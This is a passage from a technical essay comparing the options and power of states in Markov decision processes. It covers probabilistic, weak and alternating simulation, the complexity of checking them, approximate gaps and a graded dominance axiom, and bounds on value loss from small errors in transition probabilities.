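In Milner's setting, which has no probabilities, only choices can happen early or late. Coin tosses can too in an MDP, and ordinary simulation distinguishes early tosses from late ones, which seems unnecessary.

Suppose the agent at state $p$ enters a corridor, and a coin toss at the end sends it to room A or room B. At state $q$, the coin toss comes first and sends the agent into a corridor that leads only to A or one that leads only to B. The agent has no choices in either case. If we give $p$ and $q$ the same label and give all three corridors a second label, each label sequence has the same probability from $p$ as from $q$. Every goal about labels therefore has the same value at both states, even if the agent learns its goal late.

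Yet neither $p$ nor $q$ simulates the other, because the corridor with the coin toss ahead of it can't match a corridor that leads to A for certain, and vice versa.

Deng and colleagues use a more flexible version of simulation, which relates a state to a distribution over states. It matches the corridor at $p$ with an even mixture of the two corridors at $q$, so $q$ now simulates $p$. McIver, Rabehaja and Struth (*Probabilistic Concurrent Kleene Algebra*, 2013) show that for their class of systems this version is equivalent to Segala's probabilistic forward simulation.

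The reverse still fails, because an agent that can see which of the two corridors at $q$ it is in already knows which room it will reach. If offered a bet on the room, it could win every time, while an agent in the corridor at $p$ would win half the time. Deng and colleagues' tests can include such bets. But if the MDP already lists everything the agent can do, there is no bet to take, and $p$ and $q$ should tie.

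McIver and colleagues also give an algebraic law for the timing of choices:

$$x \cdot y + x \cdot z \;\le\; x \cdot (y + z).$$

Here a dot means "followed by" and a plus sign means a choice. On the left side, the agent chooses between $y$ and $z$ before doing $x$, and on the right side it chooses afterwards. The right side is never worse, and it can be strictly better when $x$ has a random result, because the agent can base its choice on that result. Suppose the light in the corridor turns green or red with equal probability. The agent's goal, fixed from the start, is to reach room A if it sees green and room B if it sees red. It always succeeds if it chooses after seeing the light, but only half the time if it chooses before.

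### Labels decide the result

A state can simulate only states with the same label. If every state has its own label, each state simulates only itself, so the dominance axiom does not constrain how distinct states compare. If all states have the same label, every state simulates every other one, because any two one-step laws can be matched by weighting each pair of next states by the product of their probabilities. The weak axiom then requires all states to have equal power.

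Useful labels lie between these extremes. Splitting a label into finer ones can remove pairs from the simulation relation but never add any. If one of the two hallways has a window and the labels include this, $s$ no longer simulates $s'$, because being in a hallway with a window now counts as a goal.

Labels also separate what matters from how the MDP divides up the world. If every state in Dreamland has the label "off", like the shutdown state, then Dreamland and shutdown simulate each other, however many states Dreamland has.

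Adding a log of past actions makes no difference either, as long as the labels ignore it. A state with a log and the same state without one then simulate each other, because the log doesn't affect what the agent can do next. A log could change the result of a majority vote over reward functions, but simulation doesn't count reward functions or swap the names of states.

For the same reason, simulation does not rank $s$ above shutdown. As with coarser descriptions of visits, ranking $s$ at least as high as shutdown would require shutdown and both rooms to share a label. Under simulation, $s$ would need that label too, which would make all four states equivalent.

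### Ignoring unobserved steps

Ordinary simulation requires one agent to match the other step for step. If a corridor labeled "hallway" leads to $s$, then $s$ does not simulate the corridor unless the agent at $s$ can also wait. Weak simulation relaxes this requirement by ignoring steps that do not change what an observer would see.

Zhang and colleagues define weak simulation for Markov chains, which are MDPs with only one action in each state. They split the possible next steps into "stutter" steps, which stay within the relation, and visible steps. They then divide each visible step's probability by the total probability of a visible step, and use weight functions to compare only the visible steps.

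Suppose two machines in a state labelled "on" try to switch themselves off. The first always succeeds. The second succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays on and tries again. The second machine's only visible step is to "off", and the rescaled probability of that step is $0.01/0.01 = 1$, so the two machines weakly simulate each other. This definition tolerates delay, but it treats a switch that works on 1% of attempts as equivalent to one that always works.

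Comparing long-run distributions produced the same tie, but weak simulation ignores even more. Suppose one machine alternates between A and B at every step. Another stays in A with probability 0.9, moves to B with probability 0.1, and always returns to A one step later. Weak simulation treats them as equivalent because both keep moving from A to B and back. But the first spends half its time in A and the second spends 10/11 of its time there, so weak simulation does not preserve even the average reward per step. It suits goals such as eventually reaching a room, but not goals that depend on how long the agent stays there.

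The details of the definition also matter. In McIver and colleagues' version, which allows choices as well as chance, an agent can take any finite number of internal steps before matching a visible one. A switch that works 99% of the time and allows retries still falls short of a perfect switch, because any finite number of attempts leaves some chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues consider only Markov chains because the earlier definition for a slightly broader class, in which a system may stop, had a flaw with no obvious fix.

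### What an agent can and cannot bring about

Verification researchers use simulation to transfer proofs between systems. They usually state the properties they prove in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about how a system changes over time. One such logic, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), can express claims such as "whatever the agent does, the probability of reaching room A is at most 0.9".

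This claim is true at the two-door state $s$. Since $s$ simulates $s'$, it must also be true at $s'$, where the highest probability is in fact 0.8. In general, Zhang and colleagues report that simulation preserves the "safe" formulas of PCTL, which limit what can happen under every policy. If $t$ simulates $s$ and no policy from $t$ causes an accident with probability above 1%, then no policy from $s$ does either. The contrapositive is more useful for measuring power. If an agent at $s$ can achieve something with a certain probability, an agent at $t$ can too.

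Liveness properties require something good to happen eventually. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) states that abstractions based on simulation preserve safety properties but not liveness properties. One reason is that many models allow a system to stop at once, which avoids anything bad but also prevents the required good event. The MDPs here never stop, so a guarantee that every policy from $t$ eventually reaches an exit carries over to $s$ under ordinary simulation.

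Simulation distinguishes some states that PCTL does not. Song and colleagues give an example in which two states each lead to three final states with different labels. One state has two one-step laws, and the other has the same two and a third.

| One-step law | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| additional | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The third law does not change the highest or lowest probability of reaching any set of final states, so the two starting states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. But the third law is not a mixture of the other two, so the state with two laws does not simulate the state with three.

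Song and colleagues consider the usual relations too strict here because they want relations that match PCTL exactly, so they develop new ones. The extra strictness is justified when measuring options, for the same reason as with $g$ and $g^+$. An agent that values $s_1$ at 1, $s_3$ at 0.75 and $s_2$ at 0 can expect 0.625 with the additional law and at most 0.6 without it.

### When other agents also act

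When other agents are present, we learn little about what any one agent can bring about by listing everything that might happen from a state. Suppose an agent in the driver's seat of a car can go to A or B, while an agent in the passenger seat goes wherever the driver chooses. The car can reach the same places in both cases, so ordinary simulation treats the two situations as equivalent if we count every joint action as an option.

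Alternating simulation, which Alur and colleagues introduced for games without chance, separates the agent's choices from everyone else's. Zhang and Pang extend it to probabilistic games. To check whether $t$ simulates $s$, we go through four steps:

1. Pick any way for the agent to act at $s$, possibly at random.
2. Find a way for the agent to act at $t$ in reply.
3. Let the others act in any way at $t$.
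4. Find a way for the others to act at $s$ such that a weight function matches the two resulting distributions.

The driver's seat simulates the passenger seat because the agent in the driver's seat can drive to A, for example, and the passenger's driver could have gone there too. The passenger seat does not simulate the driver's seat, because when the agent in the driver's seat chooses A, the passenger's driver may choose B.

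Zhang and Pang prove that this relation preserves a class of formulas about what the agent can enforce, whatever the others do. The earlier value proof also works if we replace optimal value with the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee against the worst response from the others.

This worst-case view makes sense for enemies but can mislead us about friends. If two drivers are both free to go wherever they like, a passenger whose driver follows every instruction ranks no higher than one whose driver ignores instructions. If we know how the other people will behave, we can include their behaviour in the transition probabilities and use ordinary simulation. A passenger with an obedient driver then ranks as high as someone who drives themselves.

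### The cost of checking

We can compute the simulation relation by starting with every pair of states that have the same label and repeatedly removing pairs that fail the matching condition until none fail. The remaining pairs are the simulation relation. For Early and Late, the first round removes the pairs in which one of the separate corridors would have to simulate the shared one. The second round removes the pair in which Early would have to simulate Late, because no suitable pairs of corridors are left.

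On an ordinary graph with $n$ states and $m$ arrows, the standard algorithms for simulation take time proportional to $mn$. Cairo and Rizzi show why it is hard to do much better. Any algorithm that computes simulation in time proportional to $n^\alpha$ could also be used to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of zeros and ones in that time, and researchers have studied that problem for decades.

Each check takes more computation when transitions have probabilities. If a single action has to match each law, Zhang and colleagues treat the weight function as a flow through a network that carries probability from the states on one side to states that can simulate them on the other. The networks change little between rounds, so the algorithm reuses earlier flows. This lowers the time bound for Markov chains from $n^7/\log n$ to $m^2 n$. If the agent may mix actions, each check becomes a linear program,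 but the total time is still polynomial.

For the MDP with fifty states and two actions in each, next-step containment took 4,900 small linear programs. Simulation can take about six million, because in the worst case each round removes only one pair of states.

Comparing whole label sequences is much harder. Trace refinement holds when every policy from $s$ has a counterpart at $t$ that gives each label sequence the same probability. The policies may use randomness and memory.

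| What has to match | Ordinary graph | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| each step (simulation) | time proportional to $mn$ | polynomial time |
| label sequences (traces) | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

"PSPACE-complete" means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases, and "undecidable" means that no algorithm can always give the right answer. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that trace refinement for labelled MDPs is undecidable, settling a question open since 2008. The result holds even if the agent has no choices at $s$. They show that an algorithm for trace refinement could also determine whether a probabilistic machine accepts every input with probability at least 1/2, which earlier work had shown to be undecidable. The problem is hard partly because the agent at $t$ may need unlimited memory to reproduce the sequences from $s$.

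The problem becomes easier under some restrictions. Fijalkow and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the agent has no choices at $t$. If policies cannot depend on the past, the problem is decidable, and its complexity is between NP and PSPACE in the cases they study.

In the general case, simulation implies trace refinement, because if $t$ simulates $s$, the agent at $t$ can imitate every policy from $s$. Trace refinement can also hold without simulation. For example, Early can reproduce the label sequences of Late but does not simulate Late.

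## What can be said when containment holds only approximately?

Exact containment gives a yes-or-no answer, and a tiny change in the transition probabilities can reverse it. We can instead measure the largest loss, across all goals, from starting at one state instead of the other. This loss is small when containment almost holds, and measuring it leads to a dominance axiom that also covers pairs of states exact containment leaves unranked. The main difficulty is that a small mismatch at each step can accumulate into a large loss over a long horizon.

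### Errors in the probabilities

Nobody can measure transition probabilities exactly. After 90,000 attempts at a door that works 90% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of 0.001. Suppose a second state has the same options as the two-door state $s$, and we estimate the two pairs of doors separately. If the errors are independent, there is about an even chance that neither estimated option set contains the other, although the true sets are equal. More data shrinks the errors but doesn't change that chance.

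Containment is more likely to survive small errors if it has slack on every side. Suppose an agent at $s$ can set the chance of room A anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and an agent at $s'$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If each estimate is off by less than 0.05, the first range still contains the second. This is Tarsney's interiority, which the two doors satisfy only if there is no third outcome. If shutdown is also possible, a tiny change can break containment again, such as giving each door at $s$ a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to shutdown.

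Small errors can matter more when the process repeats. Suppose one machine stays on forever, and a second is identical except that it has a 0.0001 probability of breaking permanently at each step. Verification researchers compare such systems by their bisimilarity distance, which is the lowest probability, over all ways of linking the two systems' random moves, that their labels (here, "on" or "broken") ever differ. The distance is 0 if the second machine never breaks, but 1 if it has any fixed chance of breaking at each step, because it then breaks eventually with probability 1.

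*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter equivalence that rules out such jumps. It requires that the two systems' moves can be linked so that the systems reach the same state with probability 1. The two machines never share a state, so they fail this test. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pair at distance 0 passes this test exactly when its distance stays small under small errors. It also gives a polynomial-time test for pairs at other distances.

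Discounting also removes the jump, because it gives little weight to a breakdown far in the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that wants the machine to be on loses less than 0.1% of the possible value because the machine might break.

### A one-way gap

Let $W_R(x)$ be the quantity that POWER averages, which is optimal value counted from the next step and rescaled. We can define the gap from $x'$ to $x$ as the most by which $x'$ beats $x$ for any reward function between 0 and 1:

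$$\text{gap}(x',x) = \max_{0 \le R \le 1}\big[W_R(x') - W_R(x)\big].$$

The gap lies between 0 and 1. It can't be negative, because a reward of zero everywhere gives a difference of zero.

For example, let $s''$ be a state whose door A leads to room A with probability 0.8 and whose door B leads to room B with probability 0.95. From $s''$, the agent can set the chance of room A anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8, so neither $s$ nor $s''$ contains the other. An agent that wants only room B gets 0.95 from $s''$ and 0.9 from $s$. An agent that wants only room A gets 0.9 from $s$ and 0.8 from $s''$. Other rewards on the rooms give smaller differences, so $\text{gap}(s'',s) = 0.05$ and $\text{gap}(s,s'') = 0.10$.

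The convex-hull theorem implies that the gap from $x'$ to $x$ is zero exactly when the convex hull of the options at $x$ contains that of the options at $x'$, with options counted from the next step. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 makes no difference, because shifting and rescaling a reward function doesn't change which state it favours.

The gap also obeys the triangle inequality,

$$\text{gap}(x,z) \le \text{gap}(x,y) + \text{gap}(y,z).$$

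For any single reward function, the advantage of $x$ over $z$ is the advantage of $x$ over $y$ plus the advantage of $y$ over $z$. Each term is at most the corresponding gap.

This lets us account for measurement error by treating an estimated state as one more state in the chain. If each door's probabilities are off by at most 0.01, the gap between a true state and its estimate is at most 0.01 in either direction. Estimated gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 between two states then mean that the true gaps are 0.03 to 0.07 and 0.08 to 0.12, so neither true option set contains the other.

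We can also describe the gap without rewards. Suppose an agent at $x$ imitates each option at $x'$ as closely as it can, and its error is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. By the minimax theorem, the gap is the error for the option that is hardest to imitate. An agent at $s''$ can reduce the probability of room A to 5%, but an agent at $s$ can only reduce it to 10%, so the gap is 0.05.

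The gap gives sensible results for the shutdown switches, where comparing long-run distributions did not. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap from shutdown is 0.908 for the switch that works on 1% of attempts, but only 0.000001 for the switch that fails once in a million times. The gap caused by delay is also limited. If an agent at $x$ can reach $x'$ for certain in $k$ steps, the gap from $x'$ to $x$ is at most $1-\gamma^k$, which for ten steps is 0.65 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

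### A graded dominance axiom

The gap suggests an axiom that allows a limited shortfall in power:

$$P(x) \ge P(x') - c \times \text{gap}(x',x).$$

When the gap is zero, the graded axiom is the same as the weak dominance axiom. The constant $c$ has to be the same for every MDP. Within a single finite MDP, any measure that satisfies the weak axiom also satisfies the graded one if $c$ is large enough, because there are only finitely many gaps.

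POWER satisfies the axiom with $c = 1$ for every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. For each reward function, $W_R(x)$ falls short of $W_R(x')$ by no more than the gap, so the same bound holds for the averages. In the example, POWER at $s''$ is therefore at most 0.10 below and at most 0.05 above POWER at $s$. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.625 at $s''$ and 0.633 at $s$.

Empowerment satisfies the weak axiom but not the graded one. Two doors that always work give 1 bit of empowerment. If each door leads to the wrong room one time in a thousand, the gap is 0.001 but empowerment falls by 0.0114 bits, 11 times as much. If each door fails one time in a million, the fall is 21 times the gap. The ratio keeps growing as the doors become more reliable, so no fixed $c$ is large enough. A measure that counts the rooms an agent can reach with probability at least 0.9 fails more abruptly,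 dropping from two to zero when the reliability of both doors falls from 0.9 to 0.8999.

Treating gaps up to a chosen tolerance as zero would undermine the weak axiom. Take a series of two-door states whose doors have reliabilities of 0.900, 0.899, 0.898 and so on down to 0.500. With a tolerance of 0.001, each state counts as containing its neighbours, so neighbours must have equal power. After 400 steps, the first and last states must have equal power too, although the choice of door makes no difference at the last one. This happens with any positive tolerance if the steps are small enough. The graded axiom avoids the problem because the differences in power it permits between neighbours add up along the series.

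### Imitation that sometimes fails

Verification researchers relax simulation in a similar way. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) uses relations with two tolerances, one for differences in what an observer sees and another, $\delta$, for unmatched probability. If related states must have the same label, only $\delta$ remains. State $t$ then approximately simulates $s$ if, for each move at $s$, an agent at $t$ can match all but $\delta$ of the probability and keep doing so from the matched states that follow.

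If the imitation fails with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, it lasts $N$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^N$. So if an agent at $s$ can reach a room within $N$ steps with probability $p$, an agent at $t$ can do so with probability at least $p - N\delta$. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) uses approximate simulation to find lower bounds of this kind. For $\delta = 0.001$, the chance that the imitation has failed is at most 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

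Errors also add up when we chain relations. If $t$ simulates $s$ with tolerance $\delta_1$ and $u$ simulates $t$ with tolerance $\delta_2$, then $u$ simulates $s$ with tolerance $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, because the combined imitation fails only if one of its two parts fails.

A distance tracks these errors without a fixed tolerance. In *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics*, de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues (2008) define the distance between two states as the largest difference in their values over a class of properties. They also develop one-way versions that generalise simulation. In *Behavioural Preorders on Stochastic Systems*, Pedersen (2018) argues for such distances on the grounds that all measurements contain errors, and measures how much faster or slower one system is than another.

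The most relevant recent work, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026), uses a game to define a one-way distance between states. A challenger chooses an action at the first state, and a matcher chooses an action at the second and decides how to pair the possible results. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and play continues from the next pair of states. The value of the game is at least the amount by which the first state's optimal value exceeds the second's.

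Zurek and colleagues fix one reward function, but we can adapt the game to cover many by scoring 1 whenever the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The value of the adapted game is an upper bound on the advantage for every label-based reward function with values between 0 and 1.

Before we can use this game to compare options, we need to let the matcher pair results with a mixture of actions, as in probabilistic simulation. The game currently makes the matcher choose a single action before pairing up the results. In the two-door example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance is therefore 0.9 in both directions, although an agent at $s$ can imitate $s'$ perfectly by mixing its doors. Allowing mixtures reduces the distance from $s'$ to $s$ to zero.

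Even with this change, the distance can greatly exceed the actual loss. Early and Late tie for every label-based reward function, but the distance from Late to Early is 8.1 out of a possible 10 because Early does not simulate Late. So although a small distance guarantees that an agent with a known goal would lose little, the agent may also lose little when the distance is large.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) connects these distances with planning under uncertainty. It converts the two-way distance between two MDPs into the value of a robust MDP, an MDP whose transition probabilities are only partly known.

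### How small errors become large losses

The standard bound on value loss applies to two processes that start in the same state and have rewards between 0 and 1. If their one-step laws never differ by more than $\kappa$ in total variation, their values differ by at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Oberman proves this by replacing one process with the other one step at a time. As with the random slips discussed earlier, each mismatch can change the total reward by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing step $t$ therefore changes the value by at most $\gamma^t\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, and adding up all the steps gives the bound. With $\kappa = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100.

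This calculation can count the same loss more than once, because it can keep adding losses after an agent has nothing left to lose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a bound that avoids this double counting, and an example where the loss equals the bound. The example compares two processes. One always stays in a state worth 1 per step. The other starts in the same state, but at each step it has probability $\kappa$ of moving to a state worth nothing, where it stays. For the same $\kappa$ and $\gamma$, the second process is worth about 9.0 less than the first, which is worth 100.

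Much depends on whether the agent can recover. The last column below is for a modified example in which the agent returns to the good state with probability 0.1 at each step after a slip. All figures are percentages of the highest possible value, with $\kappa = 0.001$.

| Discount rate | Standard bound | Loss if slips are permanent | Loss if the agent can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
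| 0.99 | 10% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 1,000% | 91% | 1% |

At long horizons, the standard bound is uninformative, and a mismatch of one in a thousand can cause a loss of nearly everything or of about 1%. To judge how close two states are, we therefore need to know both the per-step error and what happens after it.

Zurek and colleagues give conditions under which an agent can always recover. Their one-way distance is finite even without discounting if the agent can travel between all states, apart from some that it eventually leaves for good, and every action has some chance of leaving the agent where it is. The matcher heads for the challenger's state, catches up when the challenger happens to stay in place, and copies it from then on, so its total loss is finite. As the horizon grows, that loss becomes a negligible share of the possible value. The two-way distance,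 which lets the challenger switch between the two positions, can be infinite even if every state is reachable from every other.

Oberman applies the standard bound to a person who follows an AI advisor's suggestions a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could do alone, then for every utility function between 0 and 1, the value the person can guarantee falls by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bounds the one-way gap, up to a change of scale. But the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is uninformative for someone who follows the advice 5% of the time. In Oberman's simplest example, such a person can lose at most 5% of the possible value.

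Working with data requires some tolerance, and the data's accuracy can determine how large it should be. To keep the standard bound below 1% of the possible value, $\kappa$ must be at most $0.01(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 0.0001, and estimating a probability of 0.9 with a standard error that small takes nine million trials. A horizon ten times as long requires a hundred times as many trials.

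How much loss to disregard is a separate question, and we cannot answer it from data. A gap of 0.0001 is one ten-thousandth of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Few people would care about a gap of that size if the worst outcome were a slightly smaller room, but many would if it were death.
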